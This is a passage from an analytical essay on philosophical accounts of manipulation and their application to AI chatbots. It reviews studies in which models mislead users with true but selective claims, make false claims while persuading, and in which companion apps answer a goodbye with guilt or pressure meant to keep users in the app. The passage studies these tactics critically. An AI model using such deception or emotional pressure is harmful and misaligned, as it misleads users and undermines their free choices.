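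Cohen also denies that hiding an intention is always deception. A buyer who doesn't tell a seller why they want an object leaves the seller ignorant but doesn't mislead them. Withholding information can deceive when someone has promised to provide it, has a professional duty to do so, or is clearly expected to. This affects the rule about aims. Most customers expect a shop's chatbot to favour the shop, so its silence about profit margins may not deceive them. The same silence from an assistant that calls itself an independent financial adviser probably would.

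### Manipulation in plain sight

Two of Klenk's counterexamples don't depend on what anyone says. In one, an estate agent fills a house with the smell of freshly baked cookies before a viewing. The buyer recognises the trick and knows that the smell isn't evidence about the house, but feels at home anyway. The other is the hard-to-cancel subscription, which designers call a "roach motel" because it is easy to enter and hard to leave, and cancelling takes just as long for a customer who understands the obstacles.

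Susser and colleagues suspect that when a temptation or a guilt trip seems both open and manipulative, the manipulator has usually tried to hide it and failed. That may well be true of the estate agent, who would presumably prefer buyers to think that someone had just been baking. It fits the subscription less well, because the company doesn't need customers to misunderstand the obstacles.

It also doesn't fit a case of Gorin's that Klenk uses against the account. Two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one of them is a recovering alcoholic. The other drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of drunkenness. He makes no secret of wanting her to relapse and lose the job, and eventually, after a stressful event, she does. A defender could say that he coerced her if she couldn't resist, or persuaded her with bad reasons if she could. But he made no threat,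 and "persuaded" is a strange word for what he did.

The hidden-influence account gets three of the five test cases with firm verdicts right. The subliminal message and the scammer's false identity are hidden, and the smoking warning is not. The account does better than a strict reading of "bypassing reason", which misses the scammer, but it still fails to classify the nagging teenager and the subscription as manipulation.

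Defining manipulation as hidden influence also produces false positives. Much of what shapes an ordinary decision goes unnoticed, including mental shortcuts that serve people well. A chatbot that puts its most useful sentence first makes the reader more likely to act on it, and few readers will notice that the order had any effect. Klenk mentions a nurse assisting at an operation, whose influence the patient fails to attend to even though nobody is hiding anything.

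Requiring an intention to hide would exclude the nurse, but not every harmless case. A writer may know that readers won't notice the effect of a clear layout, and be content with that. Susser and colleagues can exclude the layout because they also require the manipulator to exploit a weakness in the person's decision-making. They use the same idea to sort nudges. Nutrition labels are not manipulative, because they are visible and help people to reflect. Putting healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulative, because it is meant to work outside awareness and relies on a bias, although it may be justified. These verdicts are reasonable, but they now depend on the distinction between exploiting a weakness and correcting or accommodating it. A tester who has established that users didn't notice an influence would still have to decide which of these it did.

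### Telling people about the influence

If an influence is manipulative because it is hidden, disclosing it should end the manipulation. Experiments on default options, which take effect unless people choose something else, show that an influence can remain just as strong after it is disclosed. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document recording what medical treatment they would want if they became too ill to say, with some of the answers preselected. They told some participants about the defaults beforehand and others afterwards, and gave them the chance to revise their choices. The defaults continued to influence people despite the disclosure.

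Bruns and colleagues (2018), in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, distinguished hiding a default's influence from hiding its purpose. Participants in a laboratory could give money towards reducing carbon emissions, and a default amount increased what they gave. The researchers told some participants that the default might influence them, others what it was for, and a third group both. None of these disclosures significantly changed the default's effect, though this doesn't prove that disclosure had no effect. The paper's two experiments also tested only defaults, which people may keep because they take them for sensible recommendations.

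*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025) reports a similar experiment on disclosing AI authorship. 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. Some were told that an AI had written the message, others that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by nearly ten percentage points on average. About 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far they changed their minds. This is evidence about rules that require disclosing a message's source, but telling people that a system has been instructed to change their minds might make them more suspicious.

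Cohen cites an even more explicit disclosure, the open-label placebo. Doctors tell patients that a pill is a placebo, and growing evidence suggests it still helps. An honest doctor who does this probably isn't manipulating anyone, so the example is weak as a case of open manipulation. But it does show that an influence other than argument can still work after people are told exactly what it is.

If a default works equally well on people who know about it, it probably didn't work *only because* the others were unaware, so it fails Strudler's condition even when nobody discloses it. For Susser and colleagues, a default can be manipulative only if it is undisclosed, even though disclosing it doesn't change what people choose. They can defend this by pointing out that people can take an influence into account once they know about it, so someone who knows about the default and keeps it has made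 the choice their own.

That is plausible if people did take it into account. The same average effect would appear if they had read the notice and gone on as before. Klenk describes Zaire, an online marketer who is an expert in targeted advertising. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why they are appearing and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children. She would learn nothing new from a notice explaining the targeting.

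So if disclosure doesn't change a system's effect on users' choices, a designer can't tell from that alone whether the disclosure ended the manipulation or only made it visible. They could learn more by asking users, after the disclosure, whether they want the system to steer them this way, and then comparing the choices of those who say no with those of people who were never steered. If the users who objected are still moved just as far, the disclosure informed them of the influence but didn't help them resist it. If they go back to what they would otherwise have chosen, the disclosure worked as the hidden-influence account predicts.

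### Who has to notice

Klenk has a further objection that doesn't depend on the counterexamples. If manipulation must be hidden, then an influence that the person uncovers was not manipulation. Suppose a car salesman tries to exploit a buyer's pride by asking what his colleagues will think when they see him in the more expensive model. On this view, the same question from the salesman is manipulation if the buyer is too tired to see through it, but not if he sees through it, perhaps by a lucky guess.

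Klenk thinks this puts responsibility in the wrong place. If people can prevent manipulation by noticing it, they may seem to have a duty to notice, and to be partly at fault when they don't. Governments may then prefer to teach the public to spot tricks, because that is politically easier than restricting the companies that use them. Similarly, an AI company could publish a guide to its chatbot's persuasive techniques and treat any user who fell for one as careless.

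The best reply is to define manipulation by the attempt to hide the influence. The salesman is then at fault whether or not the buyer catches him, just as a failed fraud is still an attempted fraud. Klenk answers that Susser and colleagues reject this version, but their text doesn't clearly do so. They call "attempted covertness" central to manipulation, then say that, strictly speaking, the manipulator has succeeded only if the target remains unaware. These statements are compatible if the first describes the manipulator's act and the second describes its success. A company's duty would then depend on what it tried to conceal, and education would be an extra protection for users.

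An advantage of this version for a designer is that much of the evidence is inside the company. An instruction to a chatbot not to mention its sales target breaks the rule before any customer has spoken to the chatbot. But the change helps only where someone is hiding something. A company could comply with a rule against concealment by stating on its website that cancelling takes four phone calls and that it designed the process to wear people down. Its customers would still have to make the calls.

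## Manipulation as trickery

On the trickery account, manipulating someone means trying to give them a faulty belief, desire or emotion. Deception is therefore one form of manipulation among several, since a liar tries to give someone a false belief while a guilt-tripper tries to make someone feel guilt they don't deserve. Most people recognize a guilt trip when they are the target of one, but it can still count as manipulation because the account doesn't require the influence to go unnoticed. Anyone who holds this view has to explain what makes a desire or an emotion faulty, which is much harder than explaining what makes a belief false.

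### Noggle's ideals

The best-known version of the account is Noggle's 1996 definition. Noggle pictures the mind as having three levers, for belief, desire and emotion, each with an ideal setting. People act manipulatively when they try to move one of someone else's levers away from its ideal setting, or further away if it was already off.

Some of Noggle's examples come from Shakespeare's *Othello*. Iago, a junior officer, sets out to ruin his general by convincing him that Desdemona, Othello's wife, is having an affair with Cassio, another officer. He tries to make Othello fall short of every one of Noggle's ideals.

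A belief should be true, and people should attend to it if and only if it is true and relevant to the situation. Lies violate the first requirement. Red herrings violate the second, as do floods of trivia and deliberate omissions, such as a charity's silence about how much of its income goes on salaries. Iago asks leading questions and drops hints until Othello sees proof of adultery in a misplaced handkerchief. Noggle says Iago does this without lying outright, but in the play he also invents a night on which Cassio talked in his sleep about Desdemona. Still, he relies heavily on insinuation.

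A desire should fit the person's own beliefs about what they have most reason to do. Tempting someone violates this ideal, and so does conditioning them to want something they see no reason to want. Cassio is a better example than Othello, whose wish for revenge follows from what he has come to believe. On the night he commands the guard, Cassio tells Iago that he has a weak head for wine and doesn't want any more. Iago coaxes him into drinking anyway, without needing to give him a false belief about wine, and Cassio loses his post because of the brawl that follows.

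An emotion should suit the facts. Othello's jealousy doesn't suit them, because there is no affair. Someone can also know the facts and still feel the wrong emotion. In one of Noggle's stories, Mary has to cancel a picnic with Peter and Paul. Peter has reason to be a little sad, but Paul, who dislikes Mary, tries to make him angry with her.

Emotions also direct attention, and they should make things stand out in proportion to their relevance. Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing a restaurant, and tonight is Gretel's turn. Hansel sulks to make her give his tastes more weight than they deserve on her night to choose. She already knows what he likes, so he isn't trying to change her beliefs about that. Othello's jealousy similarly makes him think about little except the handkerchief.

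The same techniques aren't manipulative when they move someone towards the ideal. If you describe starving children in vivid detail because you think your listener cares too little about them, Noggle calls this counselling, even though it isn't rational argument. The smoking warning isn't manipulative either, provided that the officials behind it think smokers are less afraid than they should be. Noggle concludes that no list of inherently manipulative techniques can work.

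### Bad reasons and the target's interests

The philosopher Claudia Mills published a similar account in 1995. Her manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones, or faulty arguments disguised as sound ones. As Noggle quotes her, such a person is interested in "reasons not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", and will use a bad reason if it works better than a good one.

Noggle and Mills agree about most attempts to change beliefs but differ over cases in which nobody offers a reason. Someone who leaves an open bottle in front of a friend who is trying to stop drinking has tried to give the friend a desire that conflicts with the friend's own judgement, without making any argument, good or bad. Noggle's definition covers this case, but Mills's 1995 definition doesn't. Noggle thinks such treatment is frustrating partly because the manipulator has stopped offering reasons.

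Anne Barnhill's 2014 definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starts from the same ideals but makes two changes. The target must fall short of an ideal, so a failed attempt is not manipulation. Falling short in that way must also typically go against the target's interests, or probably do so in the case at hand. The second change helps with the case of the man who flatters his partner after a hard day, because a slightly inflated opinion of oneself for an evening is a faulty belief but probably a harmless one.

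Barnhill's second change makes the definition harder for a designer to check. A tester who applies Noggle's definition has to decide whether a chatbot was trying to give a user an inflated view of their business plan. Under Barnhill's, the tester also has to predict whether the inflated view will hurt the user. A company whose chatbot flatters everyone could reply that confidence is usually good for people. The condition may explain why harmless flattery seems acceptable, but it adds a test of outcomes to a definition that was mostly about process.

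### Whose ideals count

Suppose a seller tells a customer with back pain that a herbal remedy will help. The seller may or may not believe this, and it may or may not be true. The table shows the four combinations under two standards. A state of mind is faulty on the influencer-relative standard if the influencer thinks it is faulty, and on the objective standard if it is in fact faulty.

| | The remedy is useless | The remedy works |
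|---|---|---|
| The seller thinks it is useless | A swindler: manipulative on both standards | A liar who happens to speak the truth: manipulative only on the influencer-relative standard |
| The seller thinks it works | A sincere believer: manipulative only on the objective standard | An honest adviser: manipulative on neither standard |

Noggle defends the influencer-relative standard by comparing manipulation to lying. If I tell you something I think is false, I have lied even if it turns out to be true, and he thinks manipulation should work the same way. He also argues that a ban on manipulation makes little sense if people can't tell when they are breaking it. Sellers know whether they believe in the remedy, but they may be unable to tell whether it works or what state of mind the customer would consider ideal.

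A drawback of this account is that it doesn't count sincere believers as manipulators. Noggle accepts this even for a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears, but he says that holding those beliefs can be highly immoral in itself, so the sincere racist may be worse than someone who only pretends to be one. He gives the same answer about an advertiser who believes the advertisement.

Others, including Jason Hanna, prefer the objective standard. It fits the customer's complaint, since a useless remedy is useless whatever the seller thought. But it would count a doctor as a manipulator for persuading patients to accept the best treatment of the day if later trials showed that it didn't work. That seems wrong, which is a good reason to side with Noggle when judging individuals. Barnhill suspects that ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point.

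The case for Noggle's standard is weaker for companies. A seller who never reads the trials can remain sincere for years, so the standard gives sellers a reason not to read them. Klenk's indifference account addresses this carelessness directly. A company also has no single mind to consult, so it is unclear whose opinion of the reasons should count. In his 2021 survey, Noggle raises this problem for political advertisements, which may have dozens of authors.

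A chatbot makes the problem worse. Suppose a company knows its remedy is useless but gives its chatbot a leaflet saying it works. The model may have no reason to doubt the leaflet. If only the model's view counts, nobody has manipulated the customer, and companies could avoid the rule by keeping their models misinformed. An influencer-relative rule therefore also has to cover what the company knew.

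### A model that is unsure

Noggle's standard also requires evidence about the influencer's mind. To find out whether Smith is manipulating Jones by making him angry, Noggle says, we would have to know how angry Smith thinks Jones is, how angry Smith thinks Jones should be, and what effect Smith expects to have. Noggle thinks this is so hard that society should teach people to feel guilty about manipulating instead of trying to punish them for it. A designer can't rely on a model's conscience, but has some advantages over Smith's acquaintances, such as being able to rerun the conversation with different instructions.

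A false statement alone may not show whether a model is tricking the user. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that falsely tells a user, "This supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety." The model might have lacked accurate information and produced something plausible. It might have had mixed evidence but agreed with the user because its training rewarded agreement. Or it might have had an aim, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief would serve. Because the sentence is the same in all three cases, Shi and colleagues recommend telling them apart by changing the model's incentives, reading its reasoning, and checking whether its internal representations match what it says.

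Beliefs also come in degrees. Suppose that a model, asked neutrally, puts the chance that the back remedy works at 60%, then tells a customer, "This will help." In one sense it believes this, since it thinks the remedy more likely to work than not. But the wording conveys far more confidence than the model has. Leaving aside whether a model can attempt anything, a sensible influencer-relative rule would compare the two levels of confidence, so the tester would need to estimate both. If the model's figure falls to 30% when the tester removes the sales instructions, it isn't clear which figure is its belief.

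An objective rule needs an adjustment too. If a well-calibrated model describes 1,000 claims as 90% likely, about 100 will be false. If the ideal for belief is truth, the model has led its users towards about 100 faulty beliefs, even though it reported its uncertainty correctly every time. It would be fairer to compare the user's confidence with the available evidence. The designer then has to decide whether "available" means the evidence the model had or the evidence a competent search would have found. I would hold a medical assistant to the second standard.

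A designer can't infer the model's aim from its effect on users either. In *Just the Facts* (2026), conversations with an AI model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. When the researchers removed the instruction to persuade but let the model keep providing facts and counterarguments, belief still fell by 11.6 points on a 100-point scale, which was not detectably different from the drop with the original version. Removing the facts weakened the effect. Two systems with different aims can therefore change people's minds by about the same amount.

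### Misleading people with true statements

Noggle's requirement of relevance matters most when every statement is true. Suppose ten trials have tested a useless remedy, and two came out positive by chance. A trial comes out positive 80% of the time if a remedy works and 20% of the time if it doesn't. An assistant accurately describes the two positive trials to a customer but leaves out the other eight. If the customer started at even odds and takes these to be the only trials, she should multiply the odds by four for each one. That gives odds of 16 to 1 that the remedy works, or 94% confidence. With all ten results, the odds would be 4,096 to 1 against.

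The customer has reasoned correctly from what the assistant provided. A fact-checker who checks each of the assistant's sentences separately will find nothing wrong, because the problem is that the answer omits eight trials. To catch the omission, the checker has to compare what the whole answer implies with the whole record.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested something close to this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued for or against it. The researchers rated 91% of the theories false. When GPT-4o argued in favour, belief rose by about 12 points out of 100. In a further experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of its checked claims that were clearly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%,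 and the rise in belief shrank to 4.6 points.

The instruction helped a great deal, partly because the model sometimes ended up arguing against the theory when it had to stick to the facts. But belief in the theory still rose. The few remaining false claims may explain some of the increase, though belief also rose by about five points in the quarter of these conversations with the most accurate claims. Costello and colleagues think the model was "paltering", which means using true statements to mislead, for example by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. They distinguish the local truth of each claim from the global truth of the conclusion it supports.

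Most tests of AI deception check only whether individual statements are true. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks and found that all of them tested for fabrication, while 18% tested for omission. Only three touched on statements that are true but misleading, and none made them its main subject. Omission is hard to test because someone has to specify what the model should have said, and misleading emphasis is hard to test because someone has to judge what a reader would infer. *DECOR* (2026) describes a system that looks for withheld details, reframing, changes of subject and deliberate vagueness in answers that may otherwise be truthful.

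Leaving something out isn't always trickery, since no answer can include everything. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) describes a harder case. Anna is discussing abortion with Bob and knows some facts about fetal development that would probably make him doubt her pro-choice position. She thinks this doubt would be mistaken, so she doesn't mention them. Breakey calls this manipulation, provided that Anna is trying to persuade Bob and he has no compelling reason to expect her to hold such facts back.

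Anna is probably innocent under Noggle's influencer-relative standard, because she thinks the facts are irrelevant and is trying to lead Bob to a true belief. Yet Bob could reasonably object that he wanted to judge their relevance for himself. An assistant that withholds accurate information because users might misinterpret it is in Anna's position, and it would also be innocent under that standard as long as it was sincere. Breakey's condition about expectations gives a better answer, because someone who asks a general-purpose assistant for the evidence usually expects to hear both sides.

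### How chatbots changed political opinions

The largest study of AI persuasion suggests that misleading people may not require much cunning. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues. The researchers randomly varied the model, its training, the information it had about the participant, and which of eight persuasive strategies it was told to use. They measured persuasion against a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

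The most persuasive strategy was to give people facts and evidence. Models told to do this moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the participant's moral values did worse than the simple instruction, as did "deep canvassing", in which the model first draws out and listens to the person's views. Personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average.

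Training for persuasion helped some models more than that. The researchers built a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change the participant's mind most, and used it to choose each reply. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about six points to about nine. Making models larger also increased persuasion, by an estimated 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them.

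These methods seem to have worked largely by increasing the number of checkable claims. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the claims tended to become less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate 466,769 claims, after comparing its ratings on a sample with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% were accurate when the model was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% when it was given other instructions. In the conversations that the researchers expected to be most persuasive, the models made about 22 claims each, and nearly 30% of those were inaccurate.

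The false claims were probably a by-product of pushing models to produce more facts, since a model may run out of accurate ones. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but didn't become significantly more persuasive. Across the experiments, they found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims.

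The models in that study are now old, but newer ones show the same pattern. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. The number of claims again predicted persuasion, and did so better than the number of accurate claims. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated with participants' sense that the other party had lied or made things up.

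These results are a problem for the view that manipulation bypasses reason. The models gave reasons, participants could question them, and the approach closest to ordinary argument worked best, yet it still exposed people to many falsehoods. A defender of the bypassing account could reply that participants weren't really weighing the evidence, and that a long list of claims just made the case look strong. The 2026 experiments can't rule this out. But even careful listeners can't evaluate 22 claims in a few minutes with no way to check them.

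The two standards for trickery lead to different conclusions about these conversations. The researchers told most of the models to persuade, not to deceive, and the false claims don't seem to have been planned. On the influencer-relative standard, many of the conversations may therefore have involved no manipulation. On the objective standard, any participant who came to believe a false claim ended up with a faulty belief. The study didn't count such participants, because it measured opinions about policy, and a change in opinion isn't a fault in itself. The objective standard has a practical advantage for a designer, who can check the claims without knowing what the model was trying to do.

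### Pressure without a faulty state of mind

The trickery account correctly classifies three of the five firm test cases. The scammer produces a false belief, the subliminal message produces a desire that the viewer's own judgement doesn't support, and the smoking warning corrects a fear that is too weak. The account has trouble with the nagging teenager and the exhausting subscription, as the hidden-influence account does.

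Noggle could treat nagging like Hansel's sulking, as an attempt to make the parent give the phone too much weight. That may be what happens in some families, but a parent who gives in just to get some peace hasn't overestimated anything. Noggle also says that children who sulk because they sincerely believe their wants are that important aren't manipulating anyone, and many teenagers presumably believe this about phones.

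Open peer pressure raises the same difficulty. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes Taylor, who needs a cheap room in an expensive city and finds one in a fraternity house where everyone drinks heavily. He hates drinking but joins in because he feels he must to keep his place. If that belief is true, his worry is appropriate and his decision fits his reasons, so the others have put him in a bad position without giving him a faulty state of mind.

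The subscription case is slightly different. Some customers decide that cancelling is worth four phone calls, then give up after two because they are tired. They have acted against their own judgement, and Noggle's later mistake account covers such lapses. But customers who calculate that making the remaining calls would be worse than paying for the subscription have made no mistake.

In another of Klenk's cases, a politician makes sexist remarks to enrage his opponents, because he expects their anger to put off undecided voters. The anger is entirely appropriate, but he still seems to have manipulated his opponents by provoking it.

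### Which desires and emotions are ideal

To turn the trickery account into a checkable rule, a designer can make a reasonable start with beliefs by comparing what a system says and omits with the evidence. Desires and emotions need a separate standard, which users may ask the designer to justify.

Noggle's ideal for desires depends on what users themselves think they have most reason to do, so the designer doesn't have to decide what is good for them. If a user has told a shopping assistant to keep them to $50 a week, and it tempts them with a $200 coat, a tester can see the conflict in the record. The user may have changed their mind about the budget, but the assistant could ask before it mentions the coat. However, most users never state such limits, and a tester who guesses at them is deciding what people ought to want.

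Emotions are harder to check. If the health assistant tells a user to be ashamed of a meal, looking up the calories won't show whether the shame is warranted. Some people think shame is a fair response to breaking a promise to oneself, while others think nobody should ever feel ashamed of eating. A designer could ask a panel how much shame the meal deserves, but averaging their answers would only hide the disagreement.

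A designer could defend a narrow rule that forbids an emotional appeal only when the fact behind it is false or missing. The rule would catch a companion chatbot that falsely claims it will be lonely all evening to make a user feel guilty about logging off. It would allow the warning about chest pain, because the danger is real. It would probably allow the remark about the meal if the user really had broken a diet. People who think shame about food is never appropriate would count that as a missed case of manipulation. The designer could satisfy them by banning all appeals to shame, but the ban would also stop a coaching app from being harsh with users who had asked it to be.

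## Manipulation as illegitimate pressure

A parent who buys a phone to stop a teenager's requests may have reasoned well and believed nothing false. On the pressure account, the teenager has still manipulated the parent by making it harder to say no. Manipulation, on this view, is pressure that falls short of coercion. The account therefore covers cases that the other two accounts have difficulty explaining, such as nagging, sulking, peer pressure and subscriptions that are exhausting to cancel. However, much acceptable influence also makes refusing harder, so the account has to explain which pressure is illegitimate.

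### A displeased doctor and a spectrum of force

Faden, Beauchamp and King illustrate the idea with a doctor who wants a patient to take a necessary drug. The doctor could convince the patient with reasons or coerce him. In the intermediate case, the doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if the patient refuses. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course, but he feels intimidated, wants to stay on good terms with the doctor, and agrees. Refusing would have been awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult.

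The philosopher Joel Feinberg placed manipulation on a spectrum of force that runs from compulsion through coercion, manipulation, persuasion and enticement to simple requests. He thought the line between forcing people to act and merely getting them to act fell somewhere around manipulation or persuasion. But the strength of an influence is a poor guide to whether people object to it. Hardly anyone could resist a true warning that a bridge is about to collapse, but the warning isn't manipulative. A friend's sulking can be manipulative even though it is much easier to ignore.

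In Michael Kligman and Charles Culver's 1992 account, manipulation begins when someone stops trying to convince another person in good faith and deliberately puts pressure on the "manipulable features" of that person's motivation. It becomes coercion when the incentives are so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist. A tester could check for coercion by asking whether a reasonable person could have refused. Whether the influence counts as manipulation at all depends on what the influencer was trying to do, so a doctor who merely fails to hide his disappointment isn't manipulating anyone by this standard.

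As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, most of these writers claim only that pressure is sufficient for manipulation. The only counterexamples to this claim would be cases where someone applies pressure short of coercion but doesn't manipulate. A subliminal message that works without pressure is not a counterexample, because these writers accept that there are other kinds of manipulation.

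Their claim does conflict with Raz's remark that manipulation does not interfere with a person's options. Once Irving says he will end the friendship if Tonya does Y, she can no longer do Y and keep her friend. Mills reserves the word "manipulation" for influence on how a choice looks to the person making it, which seems to exclude Irving's ultimatum. The Stanford entry replies that the ultimatum tampers with Tonya's psychology at least as directly as Iago's planted handkerchief tampers with Othello's.

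### How an added cost changes a choice

Suppose a user of a companion app values logging off at 10 and staying at 8, so they would normally log off. Before they go, the companion tells them how miserable it will be alone, and the resulting guilt lowers the value of logging off by 3, to 7, so the user stays. Any reduction of more than 2 would have had the same effect.

The user hasn't miscalculated, because 8 is more than 7. On Noggle's 1996 account, the guilt could still be objectionable because it is unwarranted, but the user would also switch to staying if the company replaced the guilt with tedious confirmation screens that made leaving worse by 3. His later mistake account explains giving in to pressure as akratic, meaning that the person acts against their own judgement, but this user correctly judges that staying is now the better option.

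The companion could also keep the user by adding 3 to the value of staying, perhaps with a story they want to hear, which would bring it to 11. The user stays in both cases, but ends up with 11 after hearing the story and 8 after being made to feel guilty. A designer who measures only whether people stay can't tell pressure from an attractive offer.

That measure also leaves out people who resist. A second user values leaving at 12, feels the same guilt, and leaves anyway, ending up with 9. This user has lost 3 because of the companion's message, more than the 2 lost by the user who gave in.

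### What makes pressure illegitimate

Sam wants Nora to come to his birthday party, but she plans to go hiking that day. He could warn her that a storm is coming, or offer to lend her his car the following weekend if she comes. He could tell her honestly that he will be hurt if she misses the party. Or he could threaten not to speak to her for a month. The first three seem acceptable, while the threat is emotional blackmail, so a good test of illegitimate pressure should pick out only the threat. The table applies four possible tests.

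| Pressure is illegitimate if | Warning | Offer | Honest report of hurt | Threat to sulk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the influencer created the cost | Passes | Passes | Unclear | Fails |
| the cost is irrelevant to the merits | Passes | Fails | Passes | Unclear |
| the influencer had no right to impose the cost | Passes | Passes | Passes | Unclear |
| it exploits a weakness | Depends on Nora | Depends on Nora | Depends on Nora | Depends on Nora |

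Asking who created the unpleasant consequence comes closest. Sam didn't cause the storm, and Nora is no worse off without the car than she was before he offered it. The month of silence would be his own doing. His hurt is harder to classify, because he can't help feeling it but can choose whether to mention it, and mentioning it may make Nora feel guilty. The test also has clear false positives, such as saying "I'll hang up if you keep shouting at me" or fining library users for late books, since both create an unpleasant consequence in order to change someone's behaviour.

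Asking whether the drawback is relevant gives the right answer for the storm, which bears on the hike, and for Sam's feelings, which bear on missing his party. But the car has nothing to do with either plan, so the test rules out an innocent offer. It would also rule out paying people to do work they find dull. It is also unclear what counts as relevant. If Nora should consider everything that will follow from her choice, a month of silence is relevant. If she should consider only what would have followed without Sam's interference, we again have to ask who created the drawback.

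In 1978, the philosopher Joel Rudinow included weakness in his definition of manipulation. If weakness is the test of legitimacy, the same pressure can be legitimate for one person and illegitimate for another. Sam's threat might terrify a friend who fears abandonment, but not one who knows he will soon forget about it. Even his honest remark could overwhelm someone prone to guilt, although he might not know that. The test could require him to know about the weakness and aim at it, but it would then miss the subscription, which wears down people with no special weakness. If ordinary impatience counts as a weakness, almost any pressure could count as illegitimate.

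Vulnerability affects how much harm pressure does. The Stanford entry suggests that financial, social or emotional desperation makes people especially vulnerable to threats to worsen their situation. The loneliest users of a companion app probably have the most to lose when it acts displeased with them.

The remaining test, whether the influencer had a right to impose the burden, explains the doctor's case well. He has a duty to care for patients who disappoint him, so he isn't entitled to withdraw his goodwill from those who refuse a drug. The test also implies that the library and the person who hangs up aren't manipulating anyone. But people are generally free to decide whom they talk to, so Sam may have a right to stay silent for a month. To object to his threat, one has to say that friends owe each other better treatment. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan similarly suggests that manipulation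 is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship, which vary with the kind of relationship.

### Whether the wrong lies in some other right

In *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* (2023), the philosopher Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is never wrong just because it is manipulation. In her view, when it is wrong, it is wrong because it infringes some other right of the person being manipulated.

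Gibert's examples include a basketball player who taunts an opponent for playing it safe, to get him to take foolish risks, and a negotiator who plays on a man's ego. She thinks neither does anything wrong, although both make the other person reason worse. But she thinks it would be wrong for the negotiator to bring up sensitive information to make the man too ashamed to bargain well. Since both of the negotiator's tactics exploit a weakness, the difference must lie elsewhere, perhaps in the man's right to privacy.

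Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, defends the more common view that manipulation is wrong unless something exempts it. The conventions of sports and business can provide an exemption, just as the rules of boxing permit one person to knock another out. Parmer also objects that Gibert has no general theory of the rights she relies on. In one case, Molly truthfully tells Tom that Sue has only ever dated tall men. Tom isn't tall, and Molly hopes he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested and date Molly instead. Gibert says that Tom has a right not to be misled. Parmer finds this ad hoc, because Gibert accepts a right not to be misled but denies that there is a right not to be manipulated.

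Renzo, another critic of Gibert, thinks manipulation involves a wrong of its own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he regards exploiting a person's capacity for agency as a special way of using them as a means. If he is right, we can explain why manipulation is wrong without finding a further right that the manipulator infringed.

Neither view seems to cover the user who stays because the value of leaving has dropped from 10 to 7. Gibert's formula applies to influence on a person's reasoning "though not by providing additional reasons", but making leaving worse seems to give the user an additional reason to stay. Renzo's manipulator undermines people's efforts to respond to their reasons, but this user responds to reasons correctly.

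Even so, a designer can borrow Gibert's approach and ask what users are entitled to. Customers are normally entitled to stop using a product whenever they like, so a company that makes leaving tedious, or makes customers feel guilty about it, needs a justification. It can't use the conventions of competition as that justification, because someone who opens a companion app hasn't agreed to a contest.

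*Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) gives injustice a larger role by using it to explain what makes behaviour manipulated. A tester using this account again faces the difficulty that comes with defining manipulation as wrongful influence.

### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

Companion apps are a good place to look for this kind of pressure because some users say goodbye before they log off, and most of the companies earn more when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) audited PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, and then said goodbye with a message such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app, 1,200 in total, and two of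 the researchers classified each one.

Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies. In the other five apps, 374 of 1,000 replies (37.4%) used at least one of six tactics, with rates ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. A companion app can therefore operate without these tactics, but one example isn't enough to tell whether Flourish's business model made the difference.

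De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 people, not counting those who failed a comprehension check. Each participant talked for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then sent it a goodbye. The companion replied with either a neutral farewell or a manipulative message taken from the audit, and the participant could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. The percentages in the table are shares of the 374 manipulative replies, and they add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

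| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time stayed in the experiment | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Implies that leaving will hurt the companion | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Presses the user to answer | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
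| Describes holding the user back | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
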